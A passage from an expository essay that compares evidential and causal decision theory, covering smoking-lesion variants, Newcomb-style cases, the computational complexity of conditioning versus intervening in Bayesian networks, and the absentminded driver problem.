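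Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, saw the same gap as a possible reason to use CDT. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, he suggested that the two theories would agree for ideal agents, who could condition on all their inputs, and that CDT corrects EDT for agents who can't, by cutting the connections that would disappear if they could. He didn't think the usual smoking lesion problem supports this, because the story is unstable. If evidential reasoners don't smoke, a population of them has no correlation between smoking and the lesion, so they have no reason to abstain.

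Demski's replacement involves two kinds of robot, built in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers get 10 from smoking, and the others lose 1 because of the expense. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys all of them, whether they smoke or not, and each destroyed robot loses 100. Each robot uses its own preferences to calculate the value of an act, but its beliefs about the world don't include what those preferences are, so it can only infer them from what it does. Every robot also smokes on rare occasions as an experiment.

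A smoke-lover that follows CDT smokes, because the hunter will come for it whether or not it smokes. A smoke-lover that follows EDT almost never smokes. If EDT smoke-lovers smoked freely, smoking would be nearly conclusive evidence of being on the list. If they smoked only as often as the other robots, smoking would be no evidence of this, and they would smoke more. A commenter calculated that, with equal numbers of each kind, smoke-lovers end up smoking 1.5 times as often as the others. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of destruction instead of roughly 50%, and the extra 10 points of risk exactly offset the pleasure. Each EDT smoke-lover gives up nearly all the pleasure of smoking without being any safer.

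Another commenter reversed the result by changing the payoffs. These robots don't mind being destroyed, and smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 if it is about to be destroyed but −90 if it survives, because it then gets terribly sick. The others lose 100 by smoking whatever happens. Only a smoke-lover would smoke, so a smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that if it smokes it will be destroyed, and it smokes and gets 10. One that follows CDT calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. A different commenter thought CDT was right even here, and offered a version in which a magic sword rewards good people and torments evil ones. In this commenter's view, someone with no insight into her own character would be foolish to pick up the sword just because only a good person would want to.

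The commenter who devised the reversed case blamed an inconsistency in the calculation, in which the robot considers the possibility that it isn't a smoke-lover but values the outcome as a smoke-lover would. That seems right, and Demski admits that the robots are badly designed. In any case, his argument for CDT here is a correctness argument, because he claims that CDT gives a better answer than EDT when motives are hidden.

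### Learning from other people's choices

Another diagnosis of what goes wrong when EDT advises against smoking is that the agent treats herself as a random member of the population of smokers, although she knows something about how she is reaching her decision and many of them reached theirs in other ways. People who throw away expensive things tend to be rich, but nobody who throws away a watch concludes from this that she is rich. On this account, the agent's error is selection bias, an ordinary statistical mistake that she can correct by conditioning on more of what she knows.

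Critics reply that an evidential reasoner may not know enough. HIV patients treated with antiretroviral drugs can die more often than untreated patients, because doctors give the drugs to the sickest people. In an invented example, half of the patients are very sick. The drugs cut their risk of death from 60% to 40%, and cut everyone else's from 10% to 5%. Doctors treat 90% of the very sick and 10% of the rest. The death rate is then 36.5% among treated patients and 15% among untreated ones, even though the drugs help both groups. If doctors treated every patient, 22.5% would die, and if they treated none, 35% would.

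EDT and CDT both recommend treatment if the doctor knows how sick her patient is. The dispute is about what EDT recommends when she can't tell, even from the records. EDT can still get the right answer in those cases, though critics say that it must rely on the 36.5% and the 15%, and that anyone who avoids those figures is no longer using EDT. This doctor isn't one of the doctors in the records. They could see how sick their patients were and she can't, so her decision to treat isn't evidence of how sick her patient is. The probability that her patient dies, conditional on *her* treating him, is 22.5%, and EDT can use that figure.

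The evidential reasoner still has to find the figure, which the records don't contain. A randomised trial would provide it. Statisticians can sometimes recover such figures without a trial, but only by starting from assumptions about what influences what. Although the evidential formula has no causal term, someone with only the records needs causal knowledge to fill in its probabilities.

Prediction markets raise the same problem, as a commenter on Christiano's post pointed out. Suppose a market estimates what unemployment will be if the government passes a stimulus bill. Governments tend to pass such bills in bad times, so the estimate could be high even if the bill would reduce unemployment. A voter who uses the estimate to decide whether to support the bill is conditioning on the politicians' decision without knowing its inputs.

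### Where the arrows come from

Correlations alone don't determine which way the arrows point. For example, the diagrams A → B → C and A ← B ← C imply the same independences but disagree about what causes what. Ilya Shpitser, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, objected to Christiano's post, arguing that causal and statistical diagrams are fundamentally different kinds of object. Elsewhere he gives the example of siblings' eye colours, which are reliably correlated although neither causes the other.

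Christiano replied that the agent's own decision belongs in the diagram, and that including it can settle the direction of its arrows. Fire, smoke and the sound of an alarm form a chain, and their correlations are the same whichever way the chain runs. But someone who presses the alarm's test button doesn't expect to find a fire, so her beliefs fit a diagram in which fire leads to smoke and smoke to the alarm, not the reverse. Shpitser had also complained that no decision theory in practical use puts the agent inside the diagram. Christiano asked what EDT could be if it didn't, since the philosophical debate is largely about what an agent can infer from her own choice.

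This reply is right that the person at the alarm has the beliefs Christiano needs, but she probably has them because she knows how alarms work. If so, she still needed causal knowledge to draw the diagram.

Vassend (2022) argues in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that if evidential reasoners may arrive at their conditional probabilities in any way they like, they can set the probability of cancer given smoking equal to the probability of cancer given an intervention to smoke. EDT then recommends smoking without appealing to tickles, and no disagreement remains between the two theories. Vassend presumes that no defender of EDT would accept this solution. But if they reject it, they have to say which ways of arriving at the probabilities are legitimate.

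Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, offers an account on which the evidential reasoner isn't borrowing anything. He models it on David Lewis's view that it is part of what chance is that knowing the chances constrains how confident one should be. Price proposes that it is likewise part of what causation is that causal beliefs constrain the conditional probabilities EDT uses. When the person at the alarm says that pressing the button doesn't cause fires, she has therefore already given the information EDT requires. Price expected experts on both sides to call this a verbal trick. Surprisingly, his account also leads him to recommend taking one box in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem, where he says causation itself is strange. If he is right, a causal diagram is always a safe tool for an evidential reasoner, but its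 convenience is no argument for either evidential or causal decision theory, because the two, properly understood, aren't rivals.

### Identical agents

Christiano himself says that EDT and CDT differ when someone else's behaviour is closely tied to the agent's reasoning. Suppose two copies of a program sit in separate rooms and receive the same inputs. Each can press a button that costs it $100 and gives the other copy $1,000. The copies will do the same thing, so under EDT pressing is worth $900 and not pressing is worth nothing. Under CDT, pressing loses $100 whatever the other copy does. In an interview, Christiano guessed that most people on the street would cooperate with a twin in a case like this, though not by a large margin.

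Knowing every physical input doesn't remove the correlation here. A copy may know exactly what it has observed and what it wants, but it doesn't yet know what the program will do with that information, because it is still working that out. Christiano borrows an example from Yudkowsky in which two calculators are working on the same long multiplication. Someone who doesn't know the answer should expect their displays to agree, even if she knows everything about how they were built and which keys were pressed. A diagram that contains only physical causes implies that the displays are independent once those facts are known, so it doesn't fit her beliefs, and Christiano's argument doesn't apply to it.

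She can make the diagram fit by adding a variable for the answer, with an arrow to each display. The two copies of the program can likewise add a variable for the program's output, with arrows to both buttons. If a copy treats its decision as an intervention on that variable, the causal formula also recommends pressing. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, but orthodox causal decision theorists reject it because a mathematical fact doesn't cause anything. Adding the variable takes almost no effort. EDT and CDT disagree about whether to add it, and the effort saved by a smaller diagram doesn't help to resolve that disagreement.

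Once such variables are allowed, it is hard to find cases where EDT and this expanded form of causal reasoning differ. The forum post *Is EDT correct* asks for such a case, in which a logical fact influences both the agent's decision and something that should be unrelated to that decision. The post suggests a law of physics that affects both whether the agent chews gum and how many planets there are, but its author thinks the example fails.

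### Acts that the agent is certain not to perform

Christiano's argument works only if the cancelled factor, P(X | Z), is greater than zero. If the agent is certain that she won't smoke, calculating the probability of cancer given smoking involves dividing by zero under the usual definition of conditional probability. Intervening on the diagram still gives an answer in this case. In *EDT vs CDT 2*, Christiano (2018) acknowledged this as an important argument for CDT that he had left out of an earlier defence of EDT.

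The problem is especially awkward for his shortcut because the more fully the agent conditions on the inputs to her decision, the less uncertain she is about what she will do. In the smoking example, conditioning on the desire leaves a 5% chance that she abstains. If her choice were fully determined and she knew and understood all the inputs, every act but one would have probability zero, and she would have no other act to compare it with.

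One remedy, suggested by a commenter, is to suppose that the reasoner occasionally chooses at random and see how the conditional probabilities change as those occasions become rarer. This works if the random choices are unrelated to anything else she cares about. But if such lapses happened only to people in the early stages of cancer, smoking by accident would be conclusive evidence of cancer, no matter how rare the accidents were. The random choices therefore have to be independent of the act's other causes, which is part of the technical definition of an intervention. An evidential reasoner who specifies this kind of randomness is relying on a causal idea.

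Demski relied on this remedy when he argued, over a couple of years, that CDT and EDT are equivalent. His argument from diagrams was similar to Christiano's. The agent's observations influence its state of belief, which alone influences its act. If the agent knows its own state of belief, the act can't be evidence about anything upstream. He also argued that people could make money from a causal reasoner whose expectations differed from the evidential ones. The idea that moved him most was that an agent should eventually correct its beliefs about the results of its acts if they keep turning out wrong.

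He explains in *CDT=EDT=UDT* why he gave this up. The case that changed his mind is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. The predictor simulates the agent facing a full large box and a small box with $100 in it. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the predictor fills the real agent's large box, and otherwise it leaves that box empty. Suppose the real agent sees two full boxes. If it trusts what it sees, it can deduce that it will take only the large one, so taking both has probability zero. Having the agent occasionally choose at random doesn't help, because a perfect simulation reproduces those choices too.

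The agent can't learn from experience either. It never gets to take both boxes when the large one is full, so it could believe anything about what would happen if it did. Demski points out that a designer could make a learning agent take one box by building in a belief that taking both would be catastrophic, or make it take both by building in a belief that this would be wonderful. Experience would never correct either belief. He thinks the agent ought to realise that if it were going to take both boxes, it would never have seen the full box, at least outside the simulation. It can't work this out by conditioning on its acts.

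The natural solution is for the agent to suspect that it may be in the simulation. A full box then proves nothing about what the agent will do. But the diagrams in Demski's argument could not represent this suspicion, because in them an agent treats whatever it observes as true. His equivalence had depended on how he represented decision problems. He also came to think that the argument about losing money, which is meant to show that CDT is inconsistent over time, supported updateless decision theory rather than EDT, because EDT is inconsistent over time in other cases.

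Demski moved to a framework for agents without memory, where he thought all three theories coincide. He later marked that claim as incorrect too. He no longer endorses the direction the post recommends, but he stands by most of its observations.

### Leaving things alone

Most of these difficulties involve hidden motives, copies or predictors. Vassend thinks he has found a failure of EDT that involves none of them. In his example, a computer works most of the time but sometimes freezes. Its owner knows nothing about repairs and there is no shop nearby, so she should obviously leave it alone. Vassend thinks she can conclude this without knowing any precise probabilities, from the claims that leaving the computer alone won't change the probability that it works and that trying to repair it will lower that probability. CDT allows both claims to be true, but he argues that EDT doesn't.

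A machine that works when two of its parts match illustrates how CDT treats actions. The hidden part is equally likely to be in either of two positions, and the visible part matches it 90% of the time. If the owner forces the visible part into one position, she breaks its connection with the hidden part, and they match only half the time. If she leaves the machine alone, the causal diagram doesn't change, so the machine works 90% of the time.

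EDT has a problem here because an overall probability must be a weighted average of the probabilities given each act. Suppose the computer has frozen about one week in three, so its owner thinks it has a 2/3 chance of working next week. She also gives it a 2/3 chance if she leaves it alone and a 1/3 chance if she tries to repair it. If she has a 1/5 chance of trying, the overall probability should be 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, not 2/3. Conditioning on common causes won't remove the conflict, because the example has none.

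Vassend's proof has a gap, however. He wants it to hold even for agents who assign no probabilities to their own acts, so he requires only that some assignment would make the owner's other beliefs consistent. Giving probability 1 to leaving the computer alone always does this. The overall probability is then 2/3 and both claims are true, so there is no contradiction. The proof needs the stronger premise that trying a repair has some positive probability. That premise is reasonable for an owner who hasn't made up her mind, so the argument still has force against her.

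She can avoid this problem by giving up the first claim. Her overall probability that the computer will work is then 0.6, and supposing that she leaves it alone raises this to 2/3, so EDT still recommends leaving it alone. Vassend thinks this is a real drawback, since she can no longer match her overall probability to the computer's record, and she may have to predict her own behaviour before she can have an opinion about anything she might influence. But the record comes from weeks in which she left the computer alone, so 2/3 is the probability that it works given that she does so, and EDT can use it as such. She also doesn't need the overall probability, or any precise figures, to choose. She only has to believe that the computer is more likely to work if she leaves it alone than if she meddles with it.

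Vassend's more general complaint is that a theory of rational choice should identify the best act and explain why it is best. He grants that an evidential reasoner could keep two sets of probabilities, one for the undisturbed computer and the other for the computer together with its owner, but he can't see why she would want to. An obvious reason is convenience, since it is easier to estimate how a computer behaves than how a computer and its indecisive owner will behave together. She can use the simpler set to estimate the other without thinking that it has any special role in determining what she should do.

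### Using the diagram without accepting CDT

An evidential reasoner can use the method of deleting the causes of her decision without accepting causal decision theory (CDT), just as a surveyor can measure a field as if the Earth were flat without believing that it is. If her beliefs fit the diagram, she has conditioned on the inputs, and each act has some chance of occurring, the causal calculation ranks the acts as her own theory does. Its convenience is then a reason to use it. A causal decision theorist can reply that conditioning on the inputs works because it removes misleading correlations, and that CDT explains why they are misleading.

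Outside those conditions, the shortcut may lead an evidential reasoner to an act that she values less than the alternative. With the identical programs, it would lose her $900. If she can't tell whether she wants to smoke, it leads her to an act that she values at 437 less. A causal decision theorist would be happy with both results, but not because they took less arithmetic. The evidential reasoner also needs some grounds for thinking that the conditions hold before she relies on the diagram. In everyday decisions, past experience may be enough, but if she has to reconstruct her own decision-making to check, the diagram no longer saves her that work.

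## Whether causal expectations are cheaper to compute

An evidential reasoner has a reason to use causal diagrams only if the causal calculation takes less work than her own. It did in the smoking lesion problem, where it used three probabilities instead of seven. Anyone who defends CDT as the more tractable theory needs the causal calculation to take less work in problems too large to solve by hand as well. It does in some of them, but the advantage depends heavily on what the agent already knows and on how accurate an answer she needs.

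### Storing the agent's beliefs

Suppose an agent has beliefs about twenty yes-or-no variables, such as whether it is raining and whether the trains are running. A full list of her beliefs gives a probability to each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of answers. The probabilities add up to 1, so she can leave out the last one and list 1,048,575 numbers. Now suppose she draws a causal diagram in which no variable has more than three direct causes. Three yes-or-no causes have eight combinations of values, so she needs at most eight probabilities for each variable, or 160 in total. With thirty variables, she would need over a billion numbers for the list but at most 240 for the diagram.

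Some people think the purpose of causality is to help compress beliefs efficiently. On their view, causes are not a fundamental feature of the world that a decision theory has to mention.

If they are right, thinking in terms of causes is very convenient, but this doesn't favour CDT. The diagram contains the same beliefs as the list, so EDT can use it too. Both calculations for Cheryl and her banana started from the same five numbers. A causal reasoner can omit the numbers for her own act, but that saves at most eight of the 160.

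Compression also doesn't settle which way the arrows point, which matters for CDT but not for EDT. The chain A → B → C takes five numbers, one for A and two each for B and C, and so does the reversed chain C → B → A. Sometimes the causal direction is shorter. Three independent causes of one effect take 3 + 8 = 11 numbers, while a diagram that starts from the effect and adds the causes one at a time takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, as many as the full list. Someone who looked for the shortest description would therefore often find the causal one, but would have to guess when two directions tie.

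### Estimating by simulation

A computer can add up a million combinations, but with 200 variables there are about 10⁶⁰ of them. People often use simulation instead. They pick a value for each variable at random, starting with the causes and using the diagram's probabilities, and average the results of many runs.

To estimate an expectation under an intervention, one sets the act, runs the diagram forward repeatedly, and averages the scores. If every score is between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of the average of n runs being off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). About 18,400 runs are enough for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on how many variables the diagram has, though each run takes longer when there are more.

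The simplest way to condition on an act is to let it vary like everything else and discard the runs in which it doesn't occur. If the act has a prior probability of 0.001, this method keeps one run in a thousand, so it takes about 18.4 million runs to collect the 18,400 needed. On these figures, computing the causal expectation takes a thousandth as many runs.

But the agent can use a run discarded for one act to evaluate another. Suppose the agent has a thousand possible acts and thinks them equally likely. The 18.4 million runs then provide about 18,400 for each act. A causal reasoner who simulates every act separately also needs 18.4 million runs to get that many for each. Conditioning by this method takes more runs only for acts that the agent thinks are less likely than their alternatives.

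The evidential reasoner can use a better algorithm than discarding the runs without the act. She sets the act, as a causal reasoner would, and then weights each run by the probability the act would have had, given its causes in that run. In 1,000 simulated mornings on which Cheryl eats a banana, she has the deficiency on about 200 and gets a migraine on 180 of those. She also gets a migraine on about 80 of the other 800. CDT's estimate for a migraine is (180 + 80)/1,000 = 0.26. EDT gives each deficient morning a weight of 0.9 and each of the others 0.1, so its estimate is (180 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.1)/(200 × 0.9 + 800 × 0.1), or about 0.65. Both estimates use the same runs. The weighting reduces precision somewhat, since the weighted average is only about as reliable as an unweighted average of 400 runs, but discarding would have left only 260.

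How well this works for an act of probability 0.001 depends on why the act is improbable. If the act has that probability whatever the state of its causes, all the weights are equal and conditioning takes no more computation than intervening. If it happens only when one very rare cause is present, nearly all the weights are zero and the method is no better than discarding samples.

Most agents also know something about their situation, and both theories require them to condition on it. For example, a doctor whose patient has a combination of symptoms found in one patient in a thousand has to take the symptoms into account before she supposes that she treats him. If she does this by discarding runs without those symptoms, she needs 18.4 million runs even under CDT. EDT needs twice as many if she thinks she is equally likely to treat him or not, so the causal method's advantage is a factor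 of two instead of a thousand.

An error of 0.01 may also be too large. In the smoking lesion, the outcomes range from −1000 to 10, so 0.01 of the scale is 10.1, which is more than the pleasure of smoking is worth. A causal reasoner can avoid this problem by simulating each person twice, once as a smoker and once as an abstainer. Whether the person gets cancer is the same both times, so smoking comes out exactly 10 ahead and a single run is enough. This method applies Weirich's proof that a causal reasoner can ignore whatever her act doesn't change. An evidential reasoner who can't tell whether she has the desire to smoke can't cancel out the cancers like this, but for her the two acts differ by 437, so a rough estimate is enough.

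### When conditioning means solving a puzzle

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve it grows with its size. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. If the steps grow with the square, for example, doubling the size quadruples the number of steps. In an exponential method, each extra variable might double it.

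Satisfiability is a famous hard problem. Suppose a host has 300 possible guests and a set of rules, such as "at least one of Ann, Ben and Carl must come" and "Ben won't come if Dora does". The problem is to decide whether any guest list satisfies every rule. The host can check any given list quickly, but there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ lists to try. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method.

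These are worst-case results. If a problem is NP-hard, then (assuming P ≠ NP) no method is fast for every instance of it, but many instances may still be easy. Cheryl's decision, for example, is an instance of an NP-hard problem, and one can solve it with a short calculation by hand.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that it is NP-hard to calculate exact probabilities in a Bayesian network, a diagram like a causal one except that its arrows needn't represent causes. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is because a network can encode satisfiability. Suppose each of the 300 guests tosses a coin to decide whether to come. The network has a variable for whether each rule is kept, and a running tally of whether all the rules so far have been kept. The tally ends in "yes" with positive probability if and only if a suitable guest list exists.

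Cooper's theorem applies to CDT as well as EDT, so calculating expected utility exactly is NP-hard under both theories. Only EDT uses conditioning, but the guest example doesn't require it. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if every rule is kept and 0 otherwise, and her act doesn't affect the guests. Then the exact expected utility of her act under CDT is the probability that all the rules are kept, and calculating it would solve the puzzle.

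Causal expectations can be easier to approximate than evidential ones. A causal reasoner with no evidence to take into account can estimate her expected utility to within 0.01 by running the diagram forward 18,400 times. (If only one list in 2 × 10⁹⁰ works, she will answer 0, which is within the permitted error.) But in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating a conditional probability is NP-hard. According to Huggins, this holds whether the permitted error is a fixed amount or a proportion of the answer. It also holds for randomised methods such as simulation, unless a widely disbelieved conjecture about them is true. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) states in its abstract that a single piece of evidence is enough to make the problem hard; an agent's act can be that evidence.

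An artificial example shows how. An agent will win a prize if a fair coin landed heads yesterday, which she cannot now affect. Hidden causes make her press a button in two circumstances. In one, the coin landed heads and a randomly chosen guest list satisfies all the host's rules. In the other, the coin landed tails and a fluke occurred that is a thousand times less likely than any particular guest list. If some list satisfies the rules, the probability of heads given that she presses is at least 0.999. If no list does, she presses only after tails, so the probability is 0. An evidential reasoner who could estimate this probability even to within 0.4 would have solved the host's puzzle. A causal reasoner can see at once that the probability of heads is 0.5 if she intervenes to press the button.

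So the premise that CDT takes less computation is provably true of one task, approximating an expectation in a known diagram for an agent with no other evidence, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. When the agent does have other evidence, applying CDT can be just as hard. Suppose the hidden causes turn on a light instead of making the agent press a button, and she sees the light come on before someone offers her a bet on the coin. She now needs the probability of heads given the light, whichever theory she follows.

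The example also relies on an act so improbable that nobody would consider it as an option. For acts with a probability of at least 0.001, discarding runs takes at most a thousand times as much computation as intervening, however large the diagram. Chavez and Cooper (1990), in *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks*, had already described a randomised method that is efficient in many circumstances, though not in the worst case, and Dagum and Luby's later paper gave a method that is efficient if the probabilities aren't extreme. Huggins spells out the condition. Each value of each variable has a highest and a lowest probability as its causes vary, and the largest ratio of highest to lowest mustn't grow faster than some power of the size of the diagram. This ratio is 9 in Cheryl's case and 0.8/0.01 = 80 in the smoking lesion. In the button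 example it is infinite, because some circumstances make pressing certain and others make it impossible.

Huggins concludes that the difficulty comes from determinism. This is awkward for EDT, because a deliberate act may be the most nearly deterministic variable in the diagram. If an agent reliably does what her beliefs and desires favour, the probability of each act given those beliefs and desires is close to 0 or 1. If she knows her beliefs and desires, she can avoid the problem by using Christiano's shortcut. Otherwise, she faces a milder version of the problem faced by the agent with the button.

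Small risks are difficult to estimate under both theories. Someone who wants to know whether a reactor's chance of meltdown is one in a million or two in a million can't use an estimate that may be wrong by 0.01, and she needs many millions of forward runs even under an intervention. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, noted that simulation has trouble with probabilities close to zero, and that it is NP-hard even to tell whether a finite number of runs would be enough. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, found that for most of the restricted kinds of puzzle he studied, even estimating the number of solutions is intractable. In the guest example, the probability that all the rules are kept is the number of suitable lists divided by the number of possible lists. A causal reasoner who needs that probability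 to within a small percentage of its true value therefore has to do this kind of counting too.

### Conditional probabilities that no program can compute

So far the obstacle has been time, but no program can compute some conditional probabilities, however long it runs. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, constructed two random quantities between 0 and 1 that a computer can simulate together to any accuracy. A program that computed the distribution of one given the exact value of the other could be used to solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do that in general, so there is no universal method for conditioning.

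The theorem concerns continuous quantities. Each exact value of such a quantity has probability zero, so the usual ratio that defines a conditional probability is zero divided by zero. A causal reasoner can still set one of the quantities and run the simulation forward, which someone might use as an argument against EDT. But an agent who chooses from a finite menu, and gives each option a nonzero probability, can calculate the ratio. This covers Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and every other decision discussed so far.

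Conditioning can still be impractical in the finite case. Ackerman and colleagues mention functions that are easy to compute but, on the assumptions behind modern cryptography, very hard to reverse. A website can scramble a password in a moment, but someone who has only the scrambled version can't feasibly find a password that would produce it. Computing the effect of an intervention on the password only requires scrambling it, whereas conditioning on the scrambled version requires reversing the process.

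A driver deciding how far to turn the wheel is closer to the theorem's case, because her act is a continuous quantity. However, Ackerman and colleagues also prove that conditioning becomes computable if independent random noise with a suitably smooth distribution affects the measurement. If the wheel's angle is the angle she intended plus a slight hand tremor, and a computer can simulate the tremor, she can condition on the angle. A causal reasoner who has to learn from an exact thermometer reading could also run into the original difficulty before she considers any act.

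### Deducing answers from partial information

The agents above already have a complete diagram, with every number filled in. A scientist more often has some assumptions and some data, and wants to know what follows from them. Suppose she assumes that smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs, and that any hidden trait that influences both smoking and cancer has no direct effect on tar. She also knows how smoking, tar and cancer correlate. To find out whether it follows that smoking raises the risk of cancer, she can look for a causal model that fits her assumptions and data but in which smoking doesn't raise the risk. If there is none, the conclusion follows.

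In *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved that adding claims about interventions doesn't move this kind of problem into a harder class. With or without interventions, the problem is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP) if the claims compare single probabilities or sums of them. If the claims involve conditional probabilities or products, the problem is, in both cases, as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem defines the class ∃ℝ, which includes NP and may be harder.

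The proof uses a shortcut that also matters for Lewis's version of CDT. One can specify a causal model by giving a probability to each full description of how the variables might respond to every intervention, but the number of descriptions grows exponentially. Mossé and colleagues show that if any model fits a set of claims, then some fitting model gives positive probability to only a few descriptions, no more than the length of the claims. A solver can therefore guess a short list of descriptions and a causal order, check quickly that they are consistent, and treat the rest as an ordinary problem about probabilities. These descriptions are much like Lewis's dependency hypotheses. By the same reasoning, the student with ten revision plans and ten possible grades could match her hundred probabilities with no more than about a hundred of her ten billion hypotheses.

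Mossé and colleagues accept that causal reasoning is harder in another way, because it requires more information. One of their examples goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two hidden coins land at random every minute. A lever is up when the coins match and down when they differ. A lamp is on whenever the first coin lands heads. It would also be on if the lever were up while the first coin was tails and the second heads, but this never happens by itself, because the lever is down when the coins differ. Someone who only watches will see the lamp on half the time whether the lever is up or down, as if the two were unconnected. But if she holds the lever up, the lamp is on three-quarters of the time, which she could not learn by watching alone.

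She still has to find out if she uses EDT. If she is about to move the lever herself, she can't rely on the record of a lever that the coins control, just as the doctor couldn't use the death rates among patients of better-informed doctors.

Whether interventions make deduction harder also depends on notation. *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (2023) points out that complexity theorists measure time relative to the length of the input, and that the earlier languages had no summation sign. Without one, a sum over twenty yes-or-no variables has to be written out as 2²⁰ (about a million) terms, so a method that takes a million steps can still count as fast. With a summation sign, the input is short and the same method counts as slow.

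*From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) determines how hard the problem is when claims may use the summation sign. Each entry in this table is a complexity class, and the problem is among the hardest in that class. Counterfactual claims compare what would happen under different interventions in the same circumstances.

| What the claims may contain | Probabilities only | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
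|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, written out in full | NP | NP | NP |
| Sums and products, written out in full | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ |
| Sums, with a summation sign | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Sums and products, with a summation sign | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ |

In the third row the classes get harder from left to right, on assumptions that most complexity theorists accept. NP^PP covers problems that one can solve by guessing and then counting, PSPACE those that need only a polynomial amount of memory, and NEXP those whose solutions may be exponentially long. Interventions add difficulty here because a short claim can now cover every possible intervention at once. Finding a model that fits is then like finding a winning strategy in a game, where each variable has to respond correctly to whatever settings the opponent chooses for the others. In the last row, which allows products as well, the difference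 disappears. (The class succ-∃ℝ contains the problems in ∃ℝ whose equations are exponentially many but have a short description.)

The third row compares CDT with reasoning about sums of unconditional probabilities, which isn't enough for EDT, so the result doesn't favour EDT even though EDT makes no use of interventions. To say that act A has a higher expected utility than act B, an evidential reasoner has to compare sums of P(S & A)/P(A) with sums of P(S & B)/P(B). Clearing the fractions produces products of probabilities, which puts the claim in the second or fourth row. A causal reasoner compares sums of P(S | do(A)) with sums of P(S | do(B)), which needs no products. That puts the claim in the first or third row, so on this reading CDT's comparisons belong to the easier class.

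That advantage is also easily lost. Most causal diagrams imply that some variables are independent, and saying that A and B are independent involves a product, since it means that P(A & B) equals P(A) × P(B). Once a causal reasoner includes such claims in her assumptions, her problem falls in the same rows as the evidential reasoner's, where interventions do not change the complexity class.

Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger (2025), in *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, found two special cases in which such problems become manageable. The first is claims about sums of plain probabilities, where each variable has only a few possible values and the links between variables that appear together form something close to a tree. They show that this result doesn't extend to claims about interventions or claims with products, so neither theory's comparisons can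 rely on it. The second is problems with few variables, each with few values. Their efficient method for these problems handles interventions and even counterfactuals, provided that the claims don't involve products. It would cover a causal comparison of the student's revision plans, but not an evidential comparison with the fractions cleared.

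## Forgetful agents, where the two theories differ in computational difficulty

CDT has its clearest computational advantage over EDT when the agent forgets things. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows that for such agents, finding a plan acceptable under a version of CDT is an easier kind of problem than finding one acceptable under a version of EDT, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard.

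An agent has imperfect recall if it forgets what it knew or did, so that it can't tell some of its decision points apart. Researchers study such agents mainly because people sometimes design programs to forget. Poker programs ignore unimportant parts of earlier play to keep the game small enough to analyse, and privacy rules may require a medical program to delete what it learned about a patient.

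### The absentminded driver

The standard example comes from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A driver is on a motorway with two exits that look the same, and when he sees an exit he can't remember whether he has already passed one. The Alignment Forum's entry *absentminded driver* gives typical payoffs of 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second, and 1 for driving past both.

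He would like to continue once and then exit, but he can't carry out that plan. He can only choose a single probability p of continuing at every exit. His expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1, so he does best to randomise.

Now suppose he sees an exit and reconsiders. He has to decide how likely it is that this is the first one, which raises the same question as the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters toss a coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. She forgets any earlier awakening. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Thirders say 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of her awakenings follow heads. Halvers say 1/2, because she knew she would wake either way.

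Each answer generalizes to a belief rule. Generalized thirding gives each decision point a probability in proportion to how often the agent's policy leads there. The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability p, so under this rule he thinks he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + p). Generalized double halving starts with complete histories, such as "continue, then exit". It gives each history that includes the agent's present situation its ordinary probability, however many times that situation occurs. Every drive reaches at least one exit, so a halver who sees an exit learns nothing about which history he is in.

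The two theories also differ on what the driver would change by deciding differently. Under CDT, he changes only his choice at the current exit and follows his old policy at the other. Under EDT, both choices change, because what he does now is evidence of what he does whenever he sees an exit.

Tewolde and colleagues pair CDT with thirding and EDT with halving. Under either pair, the best plan made in advance is always still acceptable when the agent reconsiders it, so our driver can keep p = 2/3. EDT with thirding instead maximises the average payoff per exit seen, not per drive, and recommends continuing with probability 0.53. CDT with halving accepts only a probability of about 0.74. In *The Absentminded Driver* (2008), Schwarz argued that the story seems paradoxical only if we accept thirding. In *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015), he concluded that all four combinations lead to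 different solutions, though on Tewolde and colleagues' definitions the first two agree about this driver.

### A driver for whom the standard pairs disagree

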